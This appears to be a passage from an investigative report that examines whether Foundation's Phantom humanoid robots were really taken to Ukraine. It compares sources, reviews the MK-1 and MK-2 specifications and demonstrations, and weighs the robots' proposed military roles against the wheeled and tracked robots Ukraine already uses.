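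The claim of official support is just as hard to check. eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* (2026) repeated the claim that the US government had backed the tests and Ukrainian officials had taken part, but named no agency or official. RBC-Ukraine's *Robots in real war* (2026) also reported both governments' involvement, citing the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi. It appeared a few days after CNBC's report and closely resembles it, so Militarnyi was probably repeating CNBC's report.

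Some sources continued to describe the tests in the present tense into the summer. On 30 May, an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous Humanoid Combat Robots Tested in Ukraine by US Startup* (2026) described the robots as "currently performing logistics tasks". In July, the web headline of Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) still called Foundation the "firm testing them in Ukraine".

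### The contrary evidence

On 14 November, Focal News reported that the journalist Craig Smith, who had accompanied the team, said "they never crossed the border". Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations had taken place. In a later email, LeBlanc said he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo".

In Focal News, "they" could mean the robots or the whole party. If only the robots stayed behind, LeBlanc could have gone on and seen the war he described to TIME. If everyone stopped at the border, his description must have come from another visit or from what people told him. This matters for judging LeBlanc's honesty, but either way, according to Smith, the robots did not enter Ukraine.

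Smith does not appear to have published an account of the trip. A journalist of the same name, probably the same person, hosts the podcast Eye On A.I. and interviewed LeBlanc for an episode released on 19 August. The episode's description, in Eye On A.I.'s *From Zero to 150 Robots in Just 20 Months* (2026), says Foundation is "heading to Ukraine this year to deploy on the battlefield" and does not mention a February test.

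The interview may have been recorded some time before its release, which would explain this apparently damaging omission. Twenty months after Foundation's start in April 2024 would be December 2025. If Smith and LeBlanc spoke around then, the Ukraine trip was still to come, and the description isn't evidence of what happened in February.

### Weighing the witnesses

Smith was well placed to know whether the team crossed a border, which is easy to observe and remember. Smith also has no known stake in Foundation's success. However, Smith could be honestly mistaken about the robots if they travelled separately as freight, or if someone took them across after Smith had left. Focal News also paraphrases Smith and does not say which border the team reached or why it stopped.

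Brave1 arranges tests of new equipment, so it should know about any demonstration held through official channels, and it would have had good reason to publicise a world first in Ukraine. It might not know about a private showing that Foundation arranged directly with a military unit, and it might not disclose a secret one. But a secret test seems unlikely, because Foundation was describing the test to the press within weeks.

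LeBlanc's email deserves the most weight on whether there was a demonstration, because he conceded, against his own interest, that the company had not delivered one. He was a co-founder, and TIME had described him as taking Phantom to Ukraine. But his sentence covers only the demonstration, not where the robots went, and Focal News does not reproduce the question he was answering.

Pathak had the opposite interest, because Foundation was trying to sell robots to the military when he spoke to Business Insider, and a test in a war zone would have set it apart from its rivals. The article does not make clear whether he went to Ukraine himself, so he may have relied on what colleagues told him. Still, the claim of a "closed pilot demonstration" contradicts LeBlanc's email unless the two men meant different things by a demonstration.

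### How far the robots got

The coverage conflates four claims: that the robots were sent to Ukraine, that they arrived, that Foundation demonstrated them there, and that someone used them at the front.

Foundation probably sent robots towards Ukraine. Smith's account supports this, because Smith travelled with a team trying to get there. However, nobody has published shipping papers, and Focal News does not report that Smith saw two robots on the journey.

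It is doubtful that the robots entered Ukraine. Pathak's statements and Campbell's phrase about LeBlanc support the claim that they did, but the only known independent witness to the journey says they did not. Foundation could easily answer Smith. Moving two robots of about 80 kilograms each across the border would normally create customs records, and a dated photograph from a recognisable place in Ukraine would also help.

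The robots probably were not demonstrated inside Ukraine. Brave1 denied that a demonstration took place, and LeBlanc denied giving one. The only evidence for it is Pathak's account and news reports that rely on that account. Confirmation from a Ukrainian unit that had watched the robots work could make the claim more credible, but no unit appears to have provided it.

There is no good evidence that anyone used the robots at the front. Pathak himself described a supply demonstration, and in April he told Semafor that he wanted to "validate this year and scale next year". The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'* reported in September that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former minister, aimed to have a humanoid robot kill a Russian soldier within six months. That goal suggests that humanoids had not yet fought, though it doesn't rule out an earlier supply run.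 But three days after Focal News published the denials, Wilkins repeated that Foundation had sent its robots to the front lines, "where they reportedly performed reconnaissance duties".

The claim of a first deployment in a combat theatre therefore has little support. For it to be true, the robots must at least have entered Ukraine, and even then, calling a single showing a "deployment" would be an exaggeration.

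### What Foundation says it learned

The Next Web reported that Pathak told CNBC the MK-1 tests had proved the robots could do supply pickups that now expose soldiers to danger. He told Business Insider there was "significant interest", based on what people had told the company. He did not say who was interested or whether anyone had offered to buy a robot.

If no demonstration took place in Ukraine, this was not proved there. Foundation might have shown a robot carrying supplies elsewhere, perhaps on the way, but that would only be evidence of how the robot performs in a safe place. Expressions of interest are also weak evidence of performance, since a buyer can be interested in a machine that has not yet worked.

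In describing his lessons to TIME, LeBlanc argued that humanoids could carry supplies and scout in places that drones cannot reach, such as low bunkers. He also suggested that their heat signature might resemble a person's closely enough to confuse enemy surveillance. These are reasons to run a trial, and they do not depend on a successful test. A trial might show, for instance, that a walking robot draws fire to the bunker it is supplying.

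The company has been fairly open about the MK-1's short battery life and lack of waterproofing. Engineers could have found both faults in San Francisco, so admitting them does not show that the robot went to Ukraine.

### What a field test would record

A useful report of a supply test would first give the date, the terrain, the weather, the light, the distance to the enemy and whether anyone was jamming radio signals. These conditions matter because a robot that crosses a dry concrete yard may fail in mud. The testers would also set the task in advance, such as carrying a 15-kilogram box 50 metres and through a doorway, and count every attempt. One success in one attempt is weak evidence, because a robot that fails half the time has an even chance of passing.

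Robotics Press' *$24M for a Humanoid Robot With No Public Reliability Data* lists three measures that Foundation has not published: the average time between failures, the working time on one charge, and the hours of maintenance for each hour of operation. Suppose a robot breaks down five times in ten hours of work, so its average time between failures is two hours. If breakdowns come at random at that rate, the robot has about a 22% chance of failing on a half-hour supply run. A soldier might then have to go out to recover the robot and the supplies, facing the danger the robot was supposed to remove.

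The report would also have to record human help. An engineer may steer the robot remotely, steady it with a rope or restart it after a fall, and a short video may not show any of this. Remote steering matters especially in Ukraine because it needs a radio link, which Russian forces can jam. Testers would note how many minutes a person was in control and what the robot did when the signal dropped. They could also run the same task with one of the wheeled or tracked robots that Ukrainian forces already use for supplies, to see whether legs were worth using.

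Foundation does not appear to have published any of these data for Ukraine, or the number of times a robot picked up a box. Robotics Press' *Two Phantom Units Deployed to Ukraine Frontline* advised military buyers to watch for Foundation's own report on the trip. The site called the deployment "well-sourced" but listed TIME's article as its source.

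## What the Phantom robots have been shown to do

No trial in Ukraine has been documented, so the evidence of what Phantom can do comes from Foundation's specifications and from demonstrations elsewhere. According to the specifications, the MK-1 is strong, about the size of a person, and able to walk at a brisk human pace. In front of visitors it has walked, punched and fallen over, and in July 2026 it failed to load mortar shells within 15 minutes.

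### The MK-1's body

Most accounts put the MK-1 at about 5 feet 9 inches tall and 176 pounds (80 kilograms), but Foundation's product page lists its height as 5 feet 11 inches. The figures may describe successive versions of the robot. Before the first deliveries, Pathak told Asplund, in *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, that the robot stood about 5 feet 6 inches and that the next generation would reach 5 feet 10 or 11. *Ultimate Warrior?* (Miller, 2025), written for Newsweek, describes the MK-1 as a steel and plastic machine that walks at nearly 4 miles an hour.

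The robot has five-fingered hands and 19 degrees of freedom in its upper body, according to The Next Web. A degree of freedom is one independent way a joint can move, so a shoulder that swings forwards, lifts sideways and twists has three. Extra degrees of freedom let a robot reach around obstacles, but each one usually needs its own motor and adds a movement for the software to coordinate.

Foundation's page lists 29 degrees of freedom. If that covers the whole body, subtracting the 19 in the upper body leaves ten for the legs, five in each. The 19 probably excludes the fingers, because two arms with seven each, a common design, would already use 14. Humanoid.Guide, a catalogue of humanoid robots, also lists 19 and does not specify the hands. That omission is important for a robot meant to handle weapons, since a firm grip depends on the fingers.

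Each joint has an actuator, which is a motor with gearing. In Foundation's design, the motor turns an off-centre shaft, which makes a lobed disc wobble inside a ring of pins. The disc turns far more slowly than the motor and with far more force. Foundation says the turning force, or torque, is 119 newton-metres at the shoulder and 20 at the wrist. The shoulder torque would let an arm stretched out 60 centimetres hold about 20 kilograms, less an allowance for the arm's own weight.

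Published figures for how much the robot can carry vary by a factor of two. Assembly Magazine and most other accounts give a maximum of 44 pounds (20 kilograms). Foundation's page lists 40 kilograms in one place and 20 in another, and Tangermann reported up to 80 pounds (36 kilograms). *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report that relays the company's figures, gives 40 kilograms as the load for both arms together, so 20 kilograms may be the limit for one arm.

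However, a Russian report on the robot's successor, *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов* (Antipov, 2026), put the older model's limit at 23 to 27 kilograms (about 51 to 60 pounds). Based on that range, 44 pounds is a reasonable, slightly cautious figure for a working load, and 88 pounds is hard to believe.

The MK-1 has a short battery life and is not waterproof, but Foundation's product page advertises "robust operation in any setting" and sealed actuators. Sealing the actuators would not protect electronics elsewhere in the robot from water. The page shows batteries in the upper torso but gives no running time.

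### What a 44-pound payload means

An American infantry soldier on a long march can carry 100 pounds or more of weapons, ammunition, water and equipment. An MK-1 with a 44-pound payload could carry less than half of that. A metal can of 100 belted rounds for a .50-calibre machine gun weighs about 35 pounds, so the robot could carry only one can.

If a machine-gun team needed ten of these cans from a truck 500 metres away, the robot would have to make ten round trips, or 10 kilometres in all. At its top speed of 1.7 metres a second, that would take 98 minutes, not counting time to pick up the cans, cross rough ground or change batteries. A soldier carrying a can in each hand would need five trips.

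Anything fixed to the robot also counts against its payload. With a 10-pound weapon or spare battery on board, the MK-1 could carry only 34 more pounds, slightly too little for one can. A smaller load can still be worth sending if it spares a soldier a dangerous walk. The full 44-pound payload equals the weight of 20 litres of water, roughly a day's supply for four soldiers at five litres each.

### How the robot senses and keeps its balance

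Phantom relies mainly on cameras. The Next Web counted eight and no lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The *Phantom MK1* page from Robozaps, a robot reseller, lists six cameras, an infrared sensor, an inertial measurement unit and joint encoders. The inertial unit measures tilt and rotation, and the encoders measure the angle of each joint. Together they let the computer work out the body's position even when the cameras cannot see the limbs. Robozaps labels its entry "Not verified" and gives the robot's height as 175 millimetres, so its camera count is weak evidence.

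Foundation does not appear to have published Phantom's balance software, but walking robots generally balance in a similar way. The computer estimates the position and speed of the body's centre of gravity. If the centre drifts too far, the robot pushes back with its ankles and hips or takes a step to bring a foot underneath it. Carrying a load makes balancing harder. If an 80-kilogram robot holds 20 kilograms at a point 40 centimetres in front of its own centre of gravity, the combined centre moves 8 centimetres forward, and the robot has to lean back or step forward to avoid falling.

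The actuators are supposed to help by reacting quickly and yielding to outside forces. Foundation says they respond in under 10 milliseconds and that an outside torque of less than 1 newton-metre can turn a joint, a property engineers call back-drivability. When a foot lands on a stone, the leg can give a little instead of jolting the whole body. Low friction also lets software estimate the force at a joint from the motor's current, without a separate force sensor.

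These are properties of individual joints. A robot can have excellent actuators and still fall if its software misjudges the ground.

### From an instruction to a movement

Pathak described the robot's intelligence to Asplund as two separate models. The first is a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It turns a request and information about the surroundings into what Pathak called a recipe. If someone asks for something healthy to eat, it might choose an apple and list the steps for picking it up, carrying it to the table and putting it down, with coordinates for the apple and the table.

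The language model breaks a task into steps. A second program, the action model, plans the movement for each step, including where the hand should go and when it should grip. Lower-level software then has to turn that plan into forces at the joints while keeping the robot balanced.

Pathak thought the first part was nearly a commodity, since a company could take Llama, Meta's openly available language model, and give it some extra training. He said there was no good action model to buy, so Foundation was spending much of its time building one. He called the company's approach "state-based" and said it needed less training data than the alternatives.

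Pathak did not define the term. In robotics, it usually means the model works from a compact set of numbers, such as joint angles and the positions of objects, instead of raw camera images. Such a model has less to learn, but it depends on accurate numbers. If the vision system places a mortar tube 3 centimetres to the left of its true position, the arm can miss the tube even if it carries out its plan perfectly.

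To grasp an object, the robot uses its cameras to locate it and its software to choose where to hold it. The arm then moves the hand there, the fingers close, and the robot must detect whether the object has slipped. ИноСМИ's *Стартап Трампа собрался вооружить роботов. Эксперты дают разные оценки* (2026), a Russian translation of WIRED's July article, describes such physical handling as one of the hardest unsolved problems in humanoid robotics.

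This division is also why better language models would do little to help Phantom load a mortar. The instructions to pick up a shell, hold it over the tube and let go are short and easy to write, and almost all the difficulty is in the movement.

### When a person is in control

A person can also operate Phantom remotely. In the factory system that Pathak described to Asplund, the robot works by itself until the model makes a mistake. A person then takes over so the production line does not have to stop. Foundation records the correction and uses it to train the model.

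Pathak opposed relying on teleoperation alone. A robot working around the clock would need three operators, one for each shift, so 10,000 robots would need 30,000 people. He said robots that are not autonomous are "providing no value". That is too strong for a battlefield, where moving the operator away from danger could justify the extra staff. But autonomy is a fair standard for Foundation's claims about robots that do the work themselves.

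Jesse Orrall, a video producer at the technology site CNET, tried the remote controls at Foundation's headquarters. In *Humanoid Robots Headed to War?*, Orrall describes steering an MK-1 with a virtual-reality headset. EY's *Humanoid robots going to war?*, a copy of the CNET article, mentions that the robot punched, walked and fell. The visit shows that a newcomer could make the robot move, but not that the robot can choose or aim a punch on its own.

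After a private demonstration of the robot at its New York offices, Newsweek wrote in its introduction to Miller's November 2025 article that there was "still a ways to go". Falls like those TIME's reporter saw in February are normal in robotics research, and Foundation let reporters see them rather than hiding the problem. But the robot is not ready to carry ammunition over rubble if it still falls indoors.

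Foundation has also reported demonstrations and deployments without giving their results. In August, Foundation told Fox News Digital that it had demonstrated the technology to Homeland Security officials, according to *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance*. The article describes Pathak's plans for patrols over rough ground, but a demonstration on a flat floor would provide little evidence that the robots could do this.

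In September, Tangermann reported Pathak's claim that Foundation had put about ten robots into service, including "deployments with the Air Force". Tangermann did not say what the Air Force robots did. A few months earlier, eWeek had reported that Foundation hoped to begin testing with the US military within 12 to 18 months. The company may have moved faster than it expected, or Pathak may have been counting research that involved no military tests.

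### Three attempts at a mortar

In May 2026 Foundation released footage of a Phantom loading a mortar, a short tube that fires shells in a high arc. A crew member normally drops a shell tail first into the tube. The shell slides down onto a firing pin, which sets off the propellant and launches the shell. Shells for light and medium mortars weigh roughly 4 to 10 pounds, well within the MK-1's payload.

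The job is difficult because it requires precision. The robot has to find and grip the shell, turn it upright and line it up with a tube that is only slightly wider. It must then let go cleanly and move its hands out of the way. Duncan wrote that the robot "moves gingerly" in the video.

Duncan's article does not report how many attempts Foundation filmed, whether anyone outside the company watched, or whether a person was controlling the robot. At most, the footage shows that a Phantom loaded the mortar in the take that Foundation chose to release. A robot that succeeds in 5% of attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 takes. WIRED noted that Foundation, like other companies in the field, often presents its robots as if they were fully autonomous, so the absence of a visible operator is weak evidence that the robot acted on its own.

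Reports in June described a live-fire mortar event near Las Vegas. Live ammunition makes loading a harder test, because the robot must withdraw its hands in time and stay standing through the blast. It also gives the organisers a good reason to have someone steer the robot or stand ready to stop it. If a Phantom loaded the shells, a shot would show that a shell had reached the bottom of the tube, but not whether a person was steering the robot. Foundation does not appear to have published how many attempts were made, how much control people had over the robot, or who watched.

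Focal News reported that during the July visit, the MK-1 failed to complete the mortar-loading task in 15 minutes. A trained human crew can fire more than ten shells a minute, or over 150 in that time, though the robot wouldn't need to match that speed to be useful.

Focal News does not identify the visitor, say how many times the robot tried or say whether it was working autonomously. If the software was in control, it may have misjudged the position of the shell or the tube. If a person was steering, the problem may have been the robot's hands, the controls or the operator. A broken part could also have spoiled an otherwise reliable demonstration.

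The July failure is better evidence of the robot's reliability than the May video, because Foundation had good reason to want the robot to succeed in front of a visitor and could not choose the best take afterwards. In 2026, the MK-1 could probably load a mortar under favourable conditions, at least with human help, but not dependably.

### The claim about car factories

Foundation's strongest claim of regular work is in car manufacturing. According to 刘, the company says its MK-1 robots helped build more than 24,000 cars in 2025 and worked on a production line 24 hours a day, five days a week. Foundation's videos show the robot picking and carrying materials, handing over objects and making drinks.

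A fast assembly line produces about one car a minute, so 24,000 cars would pass a single workstation in 400 hours, or a little over three weeks of the schedule Foundation describes. The total is therefore weak evidence of how much the robot did. It could have handled one part for every car, or other workers could have stepped in whenever it fell behind.

The claim would be much stronger with the name of the carmaker, the robot's task and the number of times a person had to intervene. Factory work also takes place on a flat, dry floor with parts in known positions. Success there would show that the robot can work for long periods and repeat a task consistently, which matters to an army too, but not that it can find its way through a damaged building.

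### The promises for the MK-2

Foundation intends to address the MK-1's weaknesses with a larger successor, the MK-2, whose promised payload has grown considerably. In 2025, Sacra's *Foundation* reported an expected increase of 30%, which would raise the MK-1's 44 pounds to about 57. In April 2026, Pathak told Fox Business that the MK-2 would be the strongest humanoid robot in the world. The Next Web soon gave its payload as 175 pounds, and eWeek reported Pathak's claim that it would carry twice as much as the MK-1.

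The claim that the MK-2 doubles the MK-1's carrying capacity matches 175 pounds only if the MK-1 could already carry about 88 pounds, the higher figure on Foundation's product page. The more common figure for the MK-1 is 44 pounds, and 175 pounds would be about four times that.

The Next Web expected the robot in May, but Focal News reported on 14 November that it had not yet debuted publicly. Focal News described a 6-foot, 200-pound aluminium humanoid, which Pathak said was strong enough to pick up a person. By 23 November Foundation had presented the MK-2, and Antipov put its weight at about 88 kilograms (194 pounds) and its maximum load at 90 kilograms (198 pounds).

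| Feature | MK-1 specification | MK-2 promise | What people have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 44 pounds in most accounts | Up to 198 pounds, held close to the body | Foundation's recording of an MK-2 load test on a special rig |
| Power | Short battery life, no published running time | A 3-kilowatt-hour battery lasting four to six hours | An MK-1 without a battery, during a BBC reporter's visit |
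| Weather | Not waterproof | Protected against dust and water | Foundation's recordings of the MK-2 in water and dust |
| Learning a task | Language model and action model | Some tasks after 60 demonstrations | An MK-1 that failed to load a mortar in July |

The MK-2 must hold the load close to its body because, with a load slightly heavier than the robot, their combined centre of gravity lies about halfway between the two, and the robot would have to lean back to keep its balance. A test on a rig can show that the frame and joints bear the weight, but not that the robot can climb stairs with it.

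Judging by the battery figures, the robot uses an average of 500 to 750 watts. Antipov said the running time would fall at the maximum load. If heavy lifting raised power use to 1,500 watts, for example, the battery would last two hours.

Foundation says the MK-2 has IP67 protection, which means that no dust gets in and that the robot can survive half an hour under up to a metre of water. This would fix one of the MK-1's clearest faults. The company also says it has made the joint modules about a quarter more compact and that users can replace damaged ones on site. Its engineers worked on strengthening the joints and on the robot's ability to get up after a fall.

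The new software, Cortex II, is supposed to learn a task by watching a person do it several times, so that nobody has to program each movement. Pathak said that 60 demonstrations were enough for some tasks, but Antipov does not report which ones or how often the robot then succeeds. A robot shown the same box on the same table 60 times might learn very little about handling a different box in the dark.

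The MK-2 will also have new processors from the American chipmaker AMD, under an agreement that Foundation announced on 23 July. Jain reported for Reuters that Foundation planned to use AMD's Ryzen AI Embedded X100 series and that the deal's value was undisclosed. *人形机器人全身的算力，都被AMD承包了* (ZeR0, 2026) reports that the series offers up to 16 general-purpose processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and 50 trillion AI operations a second. AMD intends the chips to handle perception, reasoning and control within a robot's tight limits on power and heat.

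The main military benefit could be less dependence on a radio link. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at a common level of precision. It would fit easily in the chips' memory, so the robot could keep planning when an enemy jammed its signal. Foundation does not appear to have said which of its models will run on the chips. AMD's role as a supplier is not evidence that it has tested the finished robot.

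AMD's schedule for the chips is consistent with Foundation's production plans. AMD began sending customers samples in June and expected volume production in the last quarter of 2026. Foundation plans to start producing the MK-2 in California in early 2027, with several hundred robots at first and several thousand by the end of the year. Antipov found no independent test showing that the MK-2 could carry its maximum load in bad weather.

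## The military jobs proposed for the robots

Press accounts of the contract and the Ukraine trip mention four jobs for Phantom: inspecting weapons and equipment, carrying weapons and supplies, surveying enemy territory, and breaching enemy sites. Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026), which summarizes Corbyn's BBC report, adds a fifth, recovering the wounded. Soldiers already do all this work, often with non-humanoid machines, so a humanoid would have to do some of it better or more cheaply to be worth using.

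### The case for a human shape

Pathak's main argument is that robots would save lives. He told NewsNation he saw them as a "first line of defense" that would reduce casualties in ground warfare. When a robot is destroyed, the army loses money, but the soldier it replaced is still alive. The same argument applies to any machine sent in a soldier's place, including a cheap wheeled one.

LeBlanc defends the robots' legs and hands by arguing that people built the world for themselves. According to Open Magazine, he argues that a humanoid could use existing tools and weapons without anyone redesigning the infrastructure. A tracked robot might need one kind of arm to open a vehicle's hatch and another to refuel it, while a good enough humanoid could do both jobs. The army would then need only one stock of spare parts and one set of trained mechanics. LeBlanc has also cited low bunkers as places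 drones cannot reach.

The argument that human-shaped robots suit places built for people applies much better to a barracks than to a battlefield. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* contrasts the level floor of a factory with the mud, rubble and shell craters a robot would have to cross in war. That terrain wasn't designed for walking, and soldiers fall into craters too. A humanoid also has the cost and weight of a whole body even when a job needs only one hand.

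### Inspecting weapons and equipment

A soldier inspecting a rifle in an armoury takes it off the rack, makes sure it is unloaded, checks the serial number against a list, works the moving parts, looks for rust or cracks and writes down any fault. A soldier inspecting a truck checks the oil, looks underneath for leaks and tests the lights. The floor is usually dry and level, and someone could walk over and help a robot that got stuck.

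Checking weapons requires the least leg movement of the four jobs, but it still requires capable hands. A camera can easily read a serial number, while pulling back a stiff bolt and noticing that it catches takes a strong grip and a good sense of force. Open Magazine reports that the MK-1 lacks the hand strength to fire a weapon, so it would probably struggle to check one properly.

A human shape is an advantage here because the racks, latches and hatches were designed for human hands. Soldiers and mechanics do most of the work today. Robot dogs and drones can carry cameras around a site, and the Air Force's project with Asylon is meant to add a humanoid to such a fleet. But a fixed camera is enough where an army only needs a picture of a gauge.

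Foundation also proposes that Phantom inspect hazards. Bomb disposal teams have used small tracked robots to inspect suspected bombs for decades. An operator drives the robot up to the object, then uses its camera and mechanical arm to examine and move the object. Many of these robots can climb stairs, and their low, wide bodies make them much less likely than a humanoid to topple onto the bomb.

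### Carrying weapons and supplies

A soldier resupplying a front-line position collects the load from a drop-off point, packs it close to the back, follows a covered route on foot and hides if a drone appears. The soldier then hands over the supplies and may help carry a wounded person back. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new grant list reads like map of war*, Ukrainian infantry carry 30 to 40 kilograms this way because Russian drones destroy nearly any motor vehicle within 20 kilometres.

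The MK-1's usual payload of 20 kilograms is about half to two-thirds of that. At its top speed, the robot would take about three and a quarter hours to walk 20 kilometres and six and a half hours to make the round trip. Even the larger battery promised for the MK-2 would last only four to six hours. Open Magazine adds that the MK-1 cannot stand up after a fall, so a fall could end the trip.

Mud is a problem for a walking robot because it repeatedly puts its whole weight on one foot. For example, an 80-kilogram robot carrying 20 kilograms, with a foot covering 250 square centimetres, would press on the ground with 0.4 kilograms per square centimetre at each step. A tracked robot weighing four times as much, 400 kilograms loaded, with 3,000 square centimetres of track on the ground, would sink less because it would press only a third as hard.

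Legs and hands could be more useful at the end of the route. A tracked robot can bring ammunition to within a few metres of a cellar, but someone then has to come out and unload it. That task is close to the supply pickup Pathak described to Business Insider. A humanoid that waited inside, fetched the boxes and carried them down the steps would walk only a short distance and could recharge between deliveries. However, nobody outside the company is known to have seen a Phantom manage steps with a load.

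Exoskeletons, powered or sprung frames that a soldier wears, are another way to move heavy loads on foot, and Ukraine is funding them too. They use the soldier's own balance and judgement but leave the soldier in danger.

Recovering the wounded is harder still. A soldier with body armour can easily weigh 90 kilograms, more than four times the MK-1's usual payload and about the maximum Foundation promises for the MK-2. A wheeled or tracked robot can carry the casualty lying flat, which is also safer for someone with a broken leg or back injury.

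### Surveying enemy territory

A scout moves to a place with a good view, stays low and watches, sometimes for hours. The scout counts troops and vehicles, notes where they are, reports by radio and leaves without being seen. A robot scout would have to cross rough ground quietly, hide, save its battery and keep a radio link.

Small flying drones now do much of this work in Ukraine. They can see farther than a person on the ground and do not have to cross mud. A humanoid might have an advantage inside buildings, because a drone can fly through an open window but cannot turn a door handle. It might also have an advantage in LeBlanc's low bunkers, although a robot that walks upright would have to crouch or crawl to enter.

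Robot dogs are the nearest precedent, and their record is poor. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine’s robot dogs failed the war test*, which relays a Forbes article, reports that they got stuck in mud and could not hide from Russian drones. A humanoid is much taller, so it would be harder to hide. Euromaidan Press elsewhere lists four-legged robots among the types that succeed at the front, but gives no example.

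LeBlanc suggested that Phantom's heat signature might pass for a person's, but that could also be a disadvantage for a scout. A drone operator who mistakes the robot for a soldier is likely to attack it. Attracting attacks would be useful in a decoy, but a heated dummy could do that job for far less money.

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's Defence Ministry, warned in May 2026 that hills, buildings and trees interfere with a ground robot's control signal far more than with a flying drone's, Euromaidan Press reported. A robot that loses the signal drops out of the mission. Euromaidan Press argues that this will apply "doubly" to a humanoid, because it also has to keep its balance. That is probably too strong, since walking robots normally run their balance software on board and can stay upright without a signal. But a humanoid that stops is a man-sized target, easier to spot than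 a tracked robot, which is fairly hard to see in long grass.

### Breaching enemy sites

Fox Business wrote that robots built for breaching would "spare American lives". When soldiers breach a door with explosives, the team approaches under cover, and one member checks how the door opens and looks for booby traps. That soldier then attaches a charge while the others watch the windows. Everyone moves back or behind a shield, the charge goes off, and the team enters before the defenders recover. Breaching is the most persuasive of the four proposed jobs for a robot because the soldier at the door may be within a metre or two of an armed enemy.

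Placing an explosive charge on a door leaves the least room for error of the proposed jobs. The robot would have to reach the door, perhaps by stairs, recognise what kind of door it is, hold the charge steady, fix it in the right place, let go and get clear. If it managed each of the six steps 90% of the time, it would complete all six only about 53% of the time. A failure could leave a live charge beside a fallen robot and warn the people inside.

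Hands help a robot attach the charge, and legs help it climb stairs, but tracked bomb-disposal robots already have an arm and can often climb stairs too. For larger obstacles such as minefields, armies use armoured vehicles with ploughs or explosive line charges. Ukrainian troops also drive ground robots packed with explosives up to enemy positions and blow them up there, so these robots do not need to place anything precisely or come back.

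Foundation's planned breaching tests with the Marine Corps would provide the first good evidence of how Phantom performs this job. Robotics Press' *Phantom (Humanoid Combat Robot)* lists the trials as "in preparation", and neither the company nor the Marines appear to have published a result.

### A decade away, or the wrong tool

Giuseppe Loianno, a professor who runs the Agile Robotics and Perception Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, told Focal News that the market expects more than the technology can provide. He put the gap at "a decade or even more", rather than two or three years. Focal News does not say which jobs he had in mind. Ten years seems too long for a robot that checks equipment on a warehouse floor with a person nearby, but it is a reasonable estimate for one that can cross rubble and place an explosive charge under fire.

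The industry is still far from working on that kind of ground. HumanoidMegaHub, which tracks the humanoid business, cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, up 45%. Theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the growth. These places can give manufacturers a lot of experience and lower the price of parts, but robots there walk on level floors and don't face an enemy.

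Scott Patterson, who spent 11 years in the Marines and now runs a San Francisco startup that makes laundry robots, argues for automating the weapon instead of using a humanoid to load it. After watching a video of the mortar demonstration, he told Focal News, "You don't need a humanoid robot for that. You just make an auto turret." The Soviet army had a self-loading mortar, the Vasilek, which dates from around 1970 and fires shells automatically from four-round clips.

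Pathak would presumably reply that armies own thousands of ordinary mortars, and that a humanoid could serve any of them without modification. That could matter to an army that cannot afford new weapons. But it would need to buy a humanoid for each mortar instead, and the humanoid would have to be reliable, which the MK-1 was not in July. Patterson is right about mortars for now, but his point is weaker for work that changes from hour to hour, because nobody can build a special machine for every task.

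Other sceptics work in the humanoid business and have no obvious reason to talk the technology down. Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps told the BBC that humanoids struggle with basic warehouse tasks, according to Open Magazine. Robert Griffin of IHMC, which holds the Navy's Squadbot contract, said the robots cannot handle open-ended uncertainty, and that soldiers have already fooled AI systems by behaving unpredictably.

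Igor Kalyayev, a computer scientist and member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told TASS in *Humanoid robots lose out in competition for combat effectiveness with drones* that humanoids were losing to drones designed for particular tasks. He called humanoids unstable, power-hungry and poor at crossing terrain. TASS is the state news agency of a country at war, so its choice of experts deserves some caution, but his technical complaints match those of the American critics.

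### What wheels and tracks deliver in Ukraine

Ukraine offers the best practical test, because its army needs these jobs done every day and will use almost anything that works. Its troops carried out more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions with ground robots in August 2026, 3.3 times as many as in January, according to Defence Ministry figures reported in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (Livingstone, 2026). The figures do not show how many robots reached their destinations or how many the Russians destroyed.

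These machines are fairly cheap. Euromaidan Press reported that by the middle of 2026, Ukrainian forces had received 1,028 of them, worth $11.7 million in all, through DOT-Chain Defence, a state-backed online marketplace. That is an average of about $11,400 each. The Defence Ministry approved 67 new models of ground robot for military use in the first half of the year, and none of them walked on two legs.

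Almost all of these robots have a human operator, who usually steers through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The work still needs people, but the robots have moved them away from the most dangerous part of it. Pathak promises the same benefit from Phantom, but Ukrainian soldiers already get it from box-shaped robots on tracks.

Some ground robots also fight. A caption in Mukhina's *War's next tech leap* (2026) describes a robot-mounted machine gun with day and thermal sights, which a soldier controls by tablet from a dugout that may be hundreds of metres away. Ukrainian units under Oleksandr Yabchanka began using such turrets in 2024. They closely resemble the "auto turret" Patterson had in mind.

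In April 2026, Ukrainian forces for the first time captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) described ground robotics as less prominent than flying drones but increasingly significant, and its headline said not to worry about "real-life Terminators" yet. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the British think tank RUSI, said in RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’* that ground robots were regularly saving soldiers' lives in evacuation, resupply and mine clearance. He thought they would struggle to hold territory, and compared using them alone to sending tanks without infantry.

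Tollast's point suggests a possible role for humanoids. Holding a position means reloading guns, repairing equipment, searching rooms and dealing with unexpected events, and current ground robots do little of that. But Griffin thinks humanoids cannot yet do such varied work.

### Why Ukraine wants humanoids anyway

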